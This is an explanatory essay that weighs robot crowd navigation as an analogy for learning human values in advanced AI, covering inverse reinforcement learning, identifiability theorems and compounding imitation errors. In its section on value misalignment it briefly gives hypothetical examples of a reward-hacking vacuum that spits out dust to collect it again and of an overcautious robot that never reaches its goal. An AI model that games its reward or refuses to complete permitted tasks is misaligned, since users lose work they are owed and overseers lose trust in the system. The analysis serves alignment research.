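# Limits of crowd navigation as an analogy for learning values for advanced AI

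## How robots learn to walk among people, and why this is compared with learning values

Social navigation is the task of moving a robot through spaces it shares with people, in a way those people find safe and acceptable. Crowd navigation is the same task among many people at once. The field goes back to the 1990s, when two museum robots, RHINO and MINERVA, drove among visitors. Its uses now include food delivery robots, airport service robots and motorised wheelchairs. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Social robot navigation*, treat social navigation as an extension of ordinary collision avoidance in which the robot also has to keep a social distance, interpret people's signals and predict where they will go.

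A robot can avoid every collision and still behave badly. Suppose it is rolling down a corridor in an American office building and someone comes the other way. It could pass on the left, pass on the right, stop, or slip by with a few centimetres to spare without hurting anybody, but the person expects it to keep right. Keeping right is a norm, a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, often without anyone having written it down. It is also a convention, a norm that solves a coordination problem. People care much more that everybody picks the same side than which side it is. *ACME* (2026), a navigation dataset that covers several cultures, defines the field by the norms that people implicitly follow in shared spaces. Because these norms are implicit, a programmer can't look them up, which makes them hard to build into a robot.

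Engineers describe the robot's side of the encounter with a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In the corridor, a situation might be the robot's position and speed plus those of everyone its sensors can detect, and an action might be a speed and a turning rate. To get a good policy they usually need some account of what "good" means, and the common one is a reward function: a numerical score for situations or actions that the robot's training tries to maximise. Alyassi and colleagues write the typical navigation reward as a weighted sum,

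r(s, a, s′) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a, s′),

where s is the present situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. Each rᵢ scores one thing, such as getting closer to the goal, hitting something or turning too sharply, and the weights wᵢ set how much each thing counts. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

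Engineers can put norms into this sum by hand. One scheme in the review by Alyassi and colleagues rewards the robot for overtaking on the left, but only if the goal is more than 3 units away (presumably metres), the person is at most 3 units ahead and at most 1 to the side, the robot is faster than the person, and their headings differ by less than 45 degrees. Someone had to choose four numerical thresholds to encode this one norm for one situation.

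The alternative is to let the robot learn from people. In imitation learning, engineers give it examples of what people did and train a policy to do likewise. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, fits a function from recorded situations to recorded actions, and it struggles when the people around the robot do something that the recordings don't contain. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would score well. The robot then plans with that function. If people in the corridor regularly walk an extra half metre to stay on the right, they must dislike being on the left at least about as much as they dislike walking the extra distance. Instead of using demonstrations, engineers can also show people two stretches of robot movement and ask which they prefer.

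Recent systems combine several of these methods. *SocialNav* (2025), a large general-purpose navigation model, learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). In unfamiliar environments, it scored 82.5 and 82.9 on two measures of social compliance, compared with 36.1 and 36.6 for an earlier system, CityWalker. The experiment that most explicitly links robot navigation to concerns about advanced AI is older and much simpler.

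### The wheelchair that kept right

*Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018) describes work with Vulcan, a robotic wheelchair at the University of Michigan. Vulcan already had a motion planner that avoided collisions. Several times a second, the planner chose the best smooth path for the next few seconds, weighing progress towards the goal against the probability of hitting something. It had no preference for either side of a corridor. Johnson and Kuipers added one that was learned from observation instead of programmed in.

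Their map divides a building into places and paths, with gateways as the boundaries between them. On this map, the wheelchair can only travel along a path or cross a gateway into the next area. For each of these actions, it recorded pedestrians' positions on a scale from 0 at their left wall to 1 at their right. It then sorted the positions into equal bins and divided the count in each bin by the total. The result is a probability distribution showing how often people walk in each part of the corridor in that kind of situation. Because the scale doesn't depend on a corridor's width or on which building it is in, counts from one corridor can guide the wheelchair in another it has never visited.

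Other people complicate the counting, because where someone walks depends on who is coming. With N possible positions across the corridor, two directions of travel and K pedestrians, there are (2N)ᴷ situations to count separately. Ten positions and five pedestrians make 3.2 million. Johnson and Kuipers reduced the number by dividing the corridor lengthwise into a few strips and recording only whether each strip was empty, held someone going the same way, or held someone coming the other way. Their worked example has two strips, which gives nine situations. At gateways, they counted only the people coming through in the opposite direction.

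Johnson and Kuipers then turned the counts into a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped. Vulcan's planner already gave each square of floor a cost for being close to an obstacle. They added a social cost, which was higher in parts of the corridor where people had walked less often. The planner works outward from the goal to compute the total cost of reaching it from every square, and the robot moves toward squares where that total is lower. The robot therefore tended to keep right, but clutter or a slow walker could override this tendency, and the part of the planner that prevents collisions worked as before. The designers made the step from "people mostly walk here" to "one ought to walk here" by treating a bias in where people walk as a norm that the robot should follow.

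Vulcan gathered its training data while driving itself around campus buildings under the old planner. For the test, it drove around a figure-of-eight loop of corridors for about 90 minutes with each planner, at various times of day. Passersby did not know about the experiment. One author stayed at the controls, ready to step in.

| Measure | Old planner | Planner with learned norms |
|---|---|---|
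| Robot's average position along corridors (0 = left wall, 1 = right wall) | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Robot's average position at gateways | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Pedestrians' average position along corridors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pedestrians' average position at gateways | 0.57 | 0.58 (no significant difference) |
| Encounters with an oncoming pedestrian | 42 | 61 |
| Share of these in which they passed on the expected side | 59.5% | 88.5% |
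| Average closest distance in passing | 0.50 m | 0.52 m (no significant difference) |

The robot's own shift to the right mostly confirms that the new penalty for being on the left worked. The side on which people passed it is more interesting. In the United States each party keeps right, so an oncoming person should pass on the robot's left. This happened in 25 of 42 encounters with the old planner and 54 of 61 with the new one. The gap between person and machine stayed at about half a metre, as Johnson and Kuipers had expected, because the learned norm doesn't affect the part of the planner that keeps a safe distance. The wheelchair therefore followed convention more often but was no safer on this measure.

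The pedestrians moved too, by 0.07 of the corridor's width, or 15 to 20 centimetres. Johnson and Kuipers conjecture that people can predict a robot more easily when it keeps right, and so follow the same norm. People may also just walk where the robot leaves them room. The statistical evidence for this result is also weaker than it looks. The spread and the test statistic imply about 1,100 position readings per planner, but there were only 42 encounters with one planner and 61 with the other, so many of the readings probably come from the same people moments apart. The passing result doesn't have this problem, because it counts each encounter once.

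Forty-two encounters in ninety minutes is about one every two minutes, so the corridor was fairly quiet, not crowded. The robot also ended up further to the right, at 0.66, than the pedestrians did under either planner. This is probably because a planner looking for the lowest-penalty position steers toward the most popular spot, while people spread out around it.

### From corridors to values

Johnson and Kuipers connect crowd navigation with human values in their opening paragraphs. They cite *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the concern that robots without social norms could cause unintended harm even while pursuing goals that humans gave them. They argue that researchers therefore need to study how machines can learn norms from experience. They chose crowd navigation partly because it involves meaningful behaviour in the physical world, and they consider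 artificial games too limited a test. They also wanted interactions that last seconds to minutes, because an experiment whose interactions took days or weeks would not be feasible.

The comparison between navigating corridors and learning values rests on a claim about what norms are. Johnson and Kuipers place norms on a spectrum, from deeply held principles about lying and stealing to conventions such as driving on the right. They hold that all norms draw individuals away from selfish choices and towards behaviour that benefits the whole society.

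Kuipers (2018) argues in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that a society gains resources when its members cooperate, that cooperation needs trust, and that norms encourage people to be trustworthy. For example, if everyone could drive anywhere on the road, they would all have to drive slowly and there would still be jams and accidents. When drivers follow a norm of keeping right, traffic is safer and faster for everyone. Similarly, he writes, people save an enormous amount of effort when they can trust that most others won't rob or kill them. A robot that takes part in society, as a driver or a carer for elderly people, must therefore understand and follow its norms.

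He thinks the moral end of the spectrum is hard. He compares the boundary between right and wrong in the space of possible situations to a fractal, a shape so intricate that simple boundaries can only approximate it. He concludes that machines will need many correctly labelled examples and will have to learn at several speeds, with quick responses in the moment and slower evaluation afterwards. This kind of learning is far more complex than counting pedestrians in bins.

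Six years later the vocabulary was more direct. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, Karnan (2024) calls the subject the value alignment problem in autonomous navigation. The danger is "value misalignment", where a robot's internal objective leads to behaviour that people did not intend. Karnan illustrates it with King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch spoiled his food and drink, and with a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust and so might spit it out to collect it again. In Karnan's navigation examples, a robot taking the shortest route to its goal might trample a flower bed or cut through a group of people who are talking. A robot could also become so cautious that it stops and never reaches its goal.

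Karnan's remedy is for robots to learn from people, through demonstrations and preference rankings. To demonstrate social behaviour, human operators steered two robots politely through indoor and outdoor spaces. Human judges found a policy trained to imitate these recordings more socially compliant than a standard planner. Karnan acknowledges that the method assumes the demonstrations already contain the aligned behaviour. In roughly 80% of cases, however, a conventional planner behaved much as the learned one did, so learning norms may have made a real difference in only about a fifth of cases.

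Robotics researchers now commonly use the language of alignment. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines misalignment as robot behaviour that violates the values of the people affected or of society, even when the user means well, and distinguishes whether a robot should do something from whether it could. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) describe the value alignment problem for autonomous robots in the same broad terms as other writers on AI, and argue that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice.

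However, "value alignment" can mean something very different in this research from what a reader would expect in a paper about superintelligence. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a simple on-screen game in which one player controls a pedestrian, the other controls a car, and each tries to cross first without a crash. They compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 of these encounters and identified three principles of successful coordination. One of these, which they call value alignment, is that the two players' attitudes complement each other, so that one claims priority and the other gives way. Five language models coordinated poorly with human players until the researchers added the three principles to their instructions. In live play, a small model with the principles built in scored nearly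 four times as much as a baseline, and 43% more than two humans playing each other. These are good results, but they concern only who goes first at a crossing.

Yang and colleagues also disagree on method with much of the work above. They hold that demonstrations and reward functions alone can't fully reveal the norms behind human coordination, and that researchers have to state these norms explicitly.

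Shared methods link the two fields more strongly than shared words do. Researchers have trained both robots in crowds and language models by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer and training a reward function on the answers. Sun (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, reviews language model alignment as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, treat expert answers as demonstrations, describe each answer by a small set of features, and learn a reward that distinguishes the experts' answers from the model's own. Roboticists do roughly the same when they infer a cost function from pedestrians' paths. If both fields use the same procedure, it is reasonable to ask whether success in one is evidence about the other.

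### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The answer depends on how much "learning values" is taken to include. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ends of a range. In ambitious value learning, the machine learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. To do this, it must understand human values well enough to judge any situation, even one no human has met, and to answer questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others.

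Narrow value learning is learning what people want within a limited domain or for near-term goals. Christiano's examples are a machine that learns that someone wants to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or to fix a bug without creating new ones. The machine may correct mistakes that the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't pursue wildly different short-term goals, even if those goals might serve the person's deeper values better. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning aims at narrow value learning. Vulcan is an extremely narrow case, with a preference about how far from the wall to drive.

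Christiano thinks researchers have dismissed narrow learning too quickly, though he acknowledges the argument that it isn't enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use that ability, which goes well beyond fixing errors they can easily spot. But people also have some clear goals that serve as means to almost anything else they want, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy. A machine that learned those goals robustly could use all its ingenuity to pursue them without settling what humanity ultimately values, and it could keep asking its users questions as circumstances changed. Christiano expects good narrow learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly simpler to control, but he admits that nobody understands the relationship very well yet.

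Someone might draw two conclusions from the wheelchair. The modest one is that machines can learn other limited preferences by watching people. The far stronger one is that better learners, given more to watch, will eventually learn human values in general. The vocabulary tends to suggest the stronger conclusion, but none of the roboticists above states it outright, and van Lier and colleagues would plainly reject it.

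### When a difference spoils an analogy

Reasoning from crowd navigation to advanced AI is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have developed some ways to judge such arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the case that people understand the source and the case they compare with it the target. Because the two are alike in certain respects, people infer that the target shares some further feature of the source. Here the source is a robot among pedestrians, the target is an advanced AI system among people in general, and the further feature is that the machine can learn what people want from what they do.

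Counting resemblances and differences is not a good test of an analogy, because a resemblance can be real and still have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, yet nobody should expect congruent line segments to cluster. Differences can be irrelevant too, so the length of a list of differences between wheelchairs and advanced AI proves nothing.

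Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, asked for a causal connection instead. The known similarities must play some part in causing, in the source, the feature that the argument carries over, and no one can have shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties. In her example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with the flow of a fluid. On her account, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was central to the fluid theory.

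The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds both of Hesse's conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin reasoned from a dozen shared properties that lightning, like the electricity in his laboratory, would be attracted to pointed metal. His argument was sensible even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Which properties are essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Paul Bartha's later version accounts for this by asking why the result holds in the source and listing whatever that explanation relies on. If the target is known to lack anything on the list, there is a critical disanalogy and the argument fails. Other differences don't matter.

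Hesse's causal condition is strict, but that matters little here because Vulcan's designers know how it learned. Vulcan has wheels and a language model doesn't, but this large difference is irrelevant because wheels played no part in why the counts revealed a norm. The pedestrians' agreement on a side is relevant. If half of them had favoured the left and half the right, the distribution would not have leaned to either side, and the wheelchair would have had no norm to learn.

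How much support the analogy needs also depends on what it is meant to establish. Johnson and Kuipers wanted a feasible place to begin studying how machines learn norms, so they needed only to show that the idea deserves investigation. Anyone who takes success in corridors as evidence that machines will learn human values has to show that the conditions that made the learning work there also hold for learning values. Six conditions seem most likely to have mattered: the robot had few actions to choose from, its choices played out within seconds, anyone present could see the results, the pedestrians shared a convention, the planner gave little weight to what it had learned, and mistakes did little harm.

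## Few actions and hand-picked features: how much behaviour reveals

A robot among pedestrians usually controls only its speed and how sharply it turns. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) lets a simulated robot choose, 25 times a second, a speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a limited change of heading. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the choice to five moves on a grid: up, down, left, right and stay.

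A short list of actions helps because a choice is only informative when compared with the alternatives. Someone who keeps right in a corridor has passed up a few other moves, which an engineer can list. Ten steps with five moves each make about 9.8 million possible sequences, but many of them pass through the same squares, so a computer can work through them square by square. A language model builds its output from small pieces of text. If it has 151,673 pieces to choose from, as the language component of *SocialNav* does, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ possible sequences of ten pieces, so nobody can list all the alternatives a writer passed up.

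Engineers also decide which features of a situation to include, such as the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed or the side of the corridor it is on. Baghi and Dudek's robot received measures of collision risk, based on two circles around it with radii of 0.65 and 1 metre, and information about the direction of its goal. Once the features are fixed, learning what people want means finding how much weight each one has.

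### From paths to weights

The usual way to find the weights is the maximum-entropy model, which gives every possible path a probability:

P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z.

f(path) lists the path's total for each feature, w lists the weights, and w · f(path) is the path's reward. Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this model, people mostly take good paths but sometimes take worse ones, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The name refers to this distribution being the most spread out of all those that match the recorded people's average feature totals. Using it therefore adds as few assumptions as possible to the recorded data.

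Suppose a pedestrian has two ways down a corridor. The direct path is 10 metres long, with 4 of those metres on the left side. The other path keeps right throughout and is 10.5 metres long. Let a be the cost of each metre walked and b the extra cost of each metre on the left. The rewards are then −10a − 4b for the direct path and −10.5a for keeping right, and the model gives

ln [P(keep right) / P(direct)] = 4b − 0.5a.

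With a = 2 and b = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1, so about 73% of people keep right.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. If 90 out of 100 people keep right, the odds are 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so 4b − 0.5a = 2.2, which infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy. The recordings fit equally well whether people don't mind walking at all (a = 0, b = 0.55) or hate it (a = 10, b = 1.8). But in another corridor, where keeping right adds a metre, people who don't mind walking would still keep right 90% of the time, and people who hate it would do so only about 6% of the time. Recordings from that corridor would therefore make it possible to work out both values. If 60 out of 100 people keep right there, then 4b − a = 0.41, which gives a ≈ 3.6 and b ≈ 1.0.

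Finding two unknown weights therefore required two suitably different corridors, and ten features would require at least ten such comparisons. A missing feature is a worse problem, because the calculation still produces an answer. If people keep right because doors open outwards from the left wall, and no feature describes doors, the fit will attribute the whole effect to a dislike of the left. The robot will then keep to the right wall even in a building where the doors are on the right.

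Real pedestrians can take far more than two paths, and most of the computation goes into calculating Z. Baghi and Dudek estimated Z from a sample of paths, and they reused paths the robot had already tried. An earlier method they used for comparison needed 72 hours of training. Changing its learning algorithm cut this to about 28 hours, which is slow but feasible.

### What the designers supplied

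Johnson and Kuipers shrank the problem much further for their wheelchair, Vulcan, from 3.2 million possible situations to as few as nine. At one new situation per second, Vulcan would have taken 37 days to go through all 3.2 million.

To get the number down to nine, the designers ignored which building the robot was in, how fast people were walking, and everyone except the nearest person in each strip of the corridor. They also decided beforehand that the norm would concern sideways position. If pedestrians on that campus also avoided walking between two people in conversation, Vulcan's counts could not have shown it.

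Choosing features in advance was normal in this field. *Analyzing the relevance of features for a social navigation task* describes most earlier work as relying on predefined, hand-coded features, such as the distance to a person, and offers a way to pick out the most useful ones. Kim and Pineau, in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a separate module to extract features before reward learning began. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, called feature selection a crucial design choice that engineers usually made ad hoc. They tested two learning algorithms with several sets of features in large simulations. According to Baghi and Dudek's review, the learned weights were better than weights tuned by hand. The algorithms learned only how to weight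 the features, which people had already chosen.

The designers usually supplied the destination too. In their simulation, Baghi and Dudek replaced one recorded pedestrian at a time with the robot and gave it that person's final position as its goal. They also discarded recordings in which people collided, so the robot never had to work out that collisions were mistakes. Kathuria and colleagues also assume that the robot knows its goal. These robots therefore learned how people like to reach a destination without having to learn which destination they want. An AI system that gives advice or runs a long project often has to find out, above all, what people want to achieve.

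### How far a plain planner gets

Much of what people want from a robot in a corridor is that it reach its destination without hitting anyone. Ordinary geometric planners, which look for short, collision-free paths, already do this. Karnan reports that they behave acceptably roughly 80% of the time, based on 138 recordings of four people driving politely by joystick over a total of 25 miles.

For each moment in the recordings, Karnan set a goal 10 metres ahead on the human driver's route and had a planner compute its own path there. Karnan then compared the two paths using the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. Plans within a distance of 1.0 (apparently metres) counted as socially compliant. The standard planner in a widely used robotics software package, move_base, passed 80% of the time. Two planners designed for moving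 among people passed about 75% of the time. When Karnan gave move_base a hand-written penalty for coming near people, its pass rate dropped to 60%. On a stricter comparison of speed and turning commands, plain move_base matched the human drivers about 60% of the time.

The 80% figure probably makes the plain planner look better than it is. Two sensible paths between the same two points 10 metres apart can't differ very much. A one-metre threshold is also coarse. Vulcan's learned norm moved the robot roughly 40 to 50 centimetres to the right, so a robot that had never learned to keep right could pass this test in the same corridor.

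The opposite error is also possible. People evidently drive politely in more than one style, so a planner may differ from one driver's path and still be polite. Karnan trained a classifier to tell two of the drivers apart from ten-second stretches of driving on the same route, and it was right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

A policy trained to imitate the drivers came much closer to them than the plain planner, move_base, on recordings held back from training, with an average distance of 0.26 instead of 1.25. On newly staged encounters, the imitation policy did much worse, while move_base performed about as well as before. Karnan and several collaborators therefore built a hybrid in which a classifier predicts whether move_base will behave roughly as a person would. If so, the robot follows move_base, and otherwise it switches to a learned planner trained only on the difficult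 cases.

They then had people meet the robots face to face and rate statements such as "The robot moved to avoid me". Ten people tested each kind of encounter. These are the average ratings for the wheeled robot, with higher scores being better:

| Encounter | Plain planner | Imitation only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on approach | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
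| Narrow doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |

The imitation-only robot sometimes failed to reach its goal, or came so close to hitting something that the experimenters had to step in. At intersections and doorways the hybrid mostly ran the plain planner, so the two scored about the same. Learning made a clear difference when robot and person met head-on, which is also where Vulcan's keeping right mattered. On a legged robot, the hybrid was again the most consistent. The plain planner did somewhat worse there, and Karnan suggests this may be because people expect something with legs to sidestep.

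If a simple planner can behave acceptably in most cases, a robot that does so in 80% of them may have learned no norms. Evidence of learning comes from the cases where the shortest safe path differs from the polite one, and an average over all cases mostly hides these. Similarly, an AI assistant that does literally what its users ask, and breaks nothing, will satisfy them most of the time. Its good record is little evidence of what it would do when the literal request differs from what the user actually wants.

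### The same behaviour, opposite values

All the calculations above assume that people choose roughly in line with what they want. This assumption affects identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the right reward function.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies people's preferences between two short stretches of behaviour. Most researchers who learn from such preferences, including those who train language models, assume that people tend to prefer the stretch with more reward. Knox and colleagues imagine one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another that escapes the wall with a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but most people would surely prefer the second.

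Their alternative model measures regret, or how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. They prove that unlimited preferences generated by this model always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, which is not guaranteed under the usual model. Whether unlimited data are enough therefore depends on how people actually choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where nobody knows how people choose. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. They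 assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation can't help.

Suppose that Ann always keeps right. Here are two explanations:

| | Ann likes the right | Ann likes the left |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping right | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for keeping left | −1 | +1 |
| How she chooses | Takes the option with the highest reward | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
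| What she does | Keeps right | Keeps right |
| What a robot would do to maximise her reward | Take her down the right | Take her down the left |

No recording of Ann can distinguish between the two, because they predict the same behaviour in every corridor. Such a pair exists for any person and any values, because behaviour stays the same if the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given.

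It is implausible that Ann is a flawless self-saboteur, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, gives little reason to reject the idea if simplicity is measured by program length. Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The saboteur's program is the ordinary one plus two minus signs, so it is barely longer.

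Some other useless explanations are even shorter, or nearly as short. Perhaps Ann wants nothing and happens to act this way, or perhaps she wants only to do exactly what she does. Adding either explanation to a program that already contains her behaviour takes only a few more lines. The researchers prove that such explanations are among the shortest available in any reasonable programming language, though what counts as reasonable is a judgement call.

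They also argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would accept is longer. It would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If that is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer.

An observer can rule out the saboteur by assuming that people generally pursue what they want and make certain familiar kinds of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and hold that no one can derive them from observation alone. People often agree about each other's wants and failings, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

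The theorem applies to pedestrians as well as to advanced AI, and Johnson and Kuipers made a normative assumption when they treated the usual place to walk as the proper one. This was safe because adults are very good at walking down corridors. Steering the wheelchair also didn't require working out which story about Ann was true, because a robot that copies her keeps to the right in both.

The two stories lead to different actions only when a machine has to do better than Ann or act for her in situations she has never faced. Both are common reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour. People want advanced AI for much the same reasons, often in areas where human choices are a far less reliable guide than they are in corridors.

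### When mistakes are informative

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, will solve the problem. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give some reason to share that hope. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and tested how well a learner could recover each person's reward.

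When the learner knew the bias, it could often learn more about what people wanted from irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality were more informative than full rationality at some strength of the bias. In one test, a driver merged into traffic with one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the behaviour removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty. Watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead removed about half of it, because that driver went off the road to overtake when speed mattered a lot to them.

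Chan and colleagues' other main result concerns a learner that treats biased people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose well and err only at random. The maximum-entropy model makes essentially this assumption. Such a learner's estimates could be worse than its guess before it watched anyone. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

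This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem to mean that values are unlearnable, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because Chan and colleagues gave the learner its normative assumption when they told it which bias to expect. They used simulated people partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function. Researchers who guessed wrongly about people's biases would also misjudge what those people wanted, and so might never discover the error. The results therefore show that a roughly correct model of human error is enough, but they don't show how researchers could tell whether their model is roughly correct.

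### Features that nobody picked

Newer systems learn their own features, which seriously weakens the contrast between crowds and the wider world. Kathuria and colleagues trained a neural network to turn an overhead image and people's recent movements into a map of rewards. But the designers still supplied quite a lot. Because they had only 15 human demonstrations, they added made-up variations and a rule that neighbouring squares on the map should have similar rewards.

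*SocialNav* goes much further. Its developers collected about 7 million training samples, including 2 million paths reconstructed from internet videos and 1.2 million images in which people had outlined the areas where it is proper to walk. Part of the system is a general model of language and images. In one example, the goal is ahead and to the right. Although nobody wrote a feature for green signals, the model detects a crossing and a green pedestrian signal straight ahead and outputs an explanation that the robot should use the crossing first.

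SocialNav still has a small number of actions, since it chooses points on a flat surface, each described by two numbers. Its designers also still define good behaviour. Its compliance scores of over 82 are the share of distance or time it spent in approved walking areas, with failed trips counted as zero. In the final stage of training, the main reward is for keeping clear of off-limits areas, and the designers describe their reward rules as hand-crafted.

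Their labelling guidelines count every indoor area without an obstacle as acceptable, so in a corridor like Vulcan's a robot would get full marks on either side. When the developers added their training data one source at a time, the package containing the human-outlined areas and written explanations raised compliance the most, from 69.8 to 78.2. Reinforcement learning without that package left compliance slightly lower than imitation alone. With learned features, the designers seem to contribute through the labels and the reward instead of a list of features.

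Language models have an enormous number of possible outputs, and nobody had to define rudeness or a broken promise for them as a numerical feature. They have still learned a great deal about what people approve of, so this learning doesn't require a tiny set of actions or a hand-written list of features. Anyone who rejects the crowd analogy only because it involves few actions and hand-picked features is relying on a limit of older methods.

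Better features don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, however. A model with ideal features could predict people perfectly, but their theorem applies even to an observer who can do that. Text, unlike pedestrians' paths, includes people's comments on their own mistakes. Someone who writes that they wasted the evening on their phone and wish they had gone to bed tells the reader that staying up was a lapse and not what they wanted.

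Believing such remarks is itself a normative assumption, because writing is behaviour too, and a thorough saboteur could write the same sentence. Most people would accept this modest assumption. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Learning from those accounts still requires some way to decide which answer is accurate.

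## Seconds against years: what a short horizon hides

A pedestrian and a robot in a corridor are each deciding where to be over the next few seconds. The robot's horizon, meaning how far ahead an agent plans or how long the effects of its choices last, is very short.

Suppose a robot of this kind looks five seconds ahead and replans five times a second. It follows only the first fifth of a second of each plan, or 4%. If it moves at one metre per second and a plan is 10 degrees off course, it drifts about 3.5 centimetres before a new plan starts from its actual position. If it followed the bad plan for the full five seconds, it would end up 87 centimetres off course, enough to hit someone in a narrow corridor.

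Replanning corrects for skidding wheels and wrong guesses about where people will walk, but not for a wrong idea of what people want. A robot that has learned to keep left among people who keep right will repeat that mistake in every plan, five times a second. The harm stays small because each encounter ends soon and leaves the corridor much the same for the next pedestrian.

### How small errors add up

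Behavioural cloning is more prone to compounding mistakes over longer horizons. The copied policy has examples only of situations the expert encountered. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

In 2010 the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Let H be the number of steps and ε the average chance, per step, that the copy chooses differently from the expert in a situation the expert would reach. If each step is worth up to one point, the copy's expected shortfall is at most about εH². One factor of H comes from the copy having H chances to make a mistake, and the other from the fact that one mistake can spoil every remaining step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports that Ross and Bagnell also showed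 this growth can occur in a problem with only three states.

Here is the calculation for a copy that errs once in 10,000 steps:

| | 50-step crossing | 5,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall if each mistake costs one point (εH) | 0.005 points | 0.5 points |
| Worst-case shortfall (εH²) | 0.25 points | 2,500 points |
| Worst case as a share of all points | 0.5% | 50% |

The second task is a hundred times as long, and its worst case is ten thousand times as large.

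At five decisions a second, though, 5,000 steps take a robot less than 17 minutes, and Vulcan drove for 90 minutes with each planner. Long drives can go well because they consist of short encounters, and a clumsy pass in one has little effect on the next. The harm from an error depends on how long its effects last. Foster and colleagues describe this with a recoverability parameter, μ, which is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Moving to the wrong side of a corridor does very little harm, while driving down a staircase could ruin the whole run. In DAgger, an interactive training method, the learner acts while the expert keeps supplying the action they would have taken. The worst-case harm then grows with μH, which is mild when mistakes are easy to recover from and no better than H² when they aren't.

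Foster and colleagues found that plain copying can also do much better than the old bound suggests. They studied behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the copy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the copy uses the same rule at every step, the shortfall grows only in proportion to H. If the total at stake is fixed, such as a single point for success, the shortfall doesn't grow with H.

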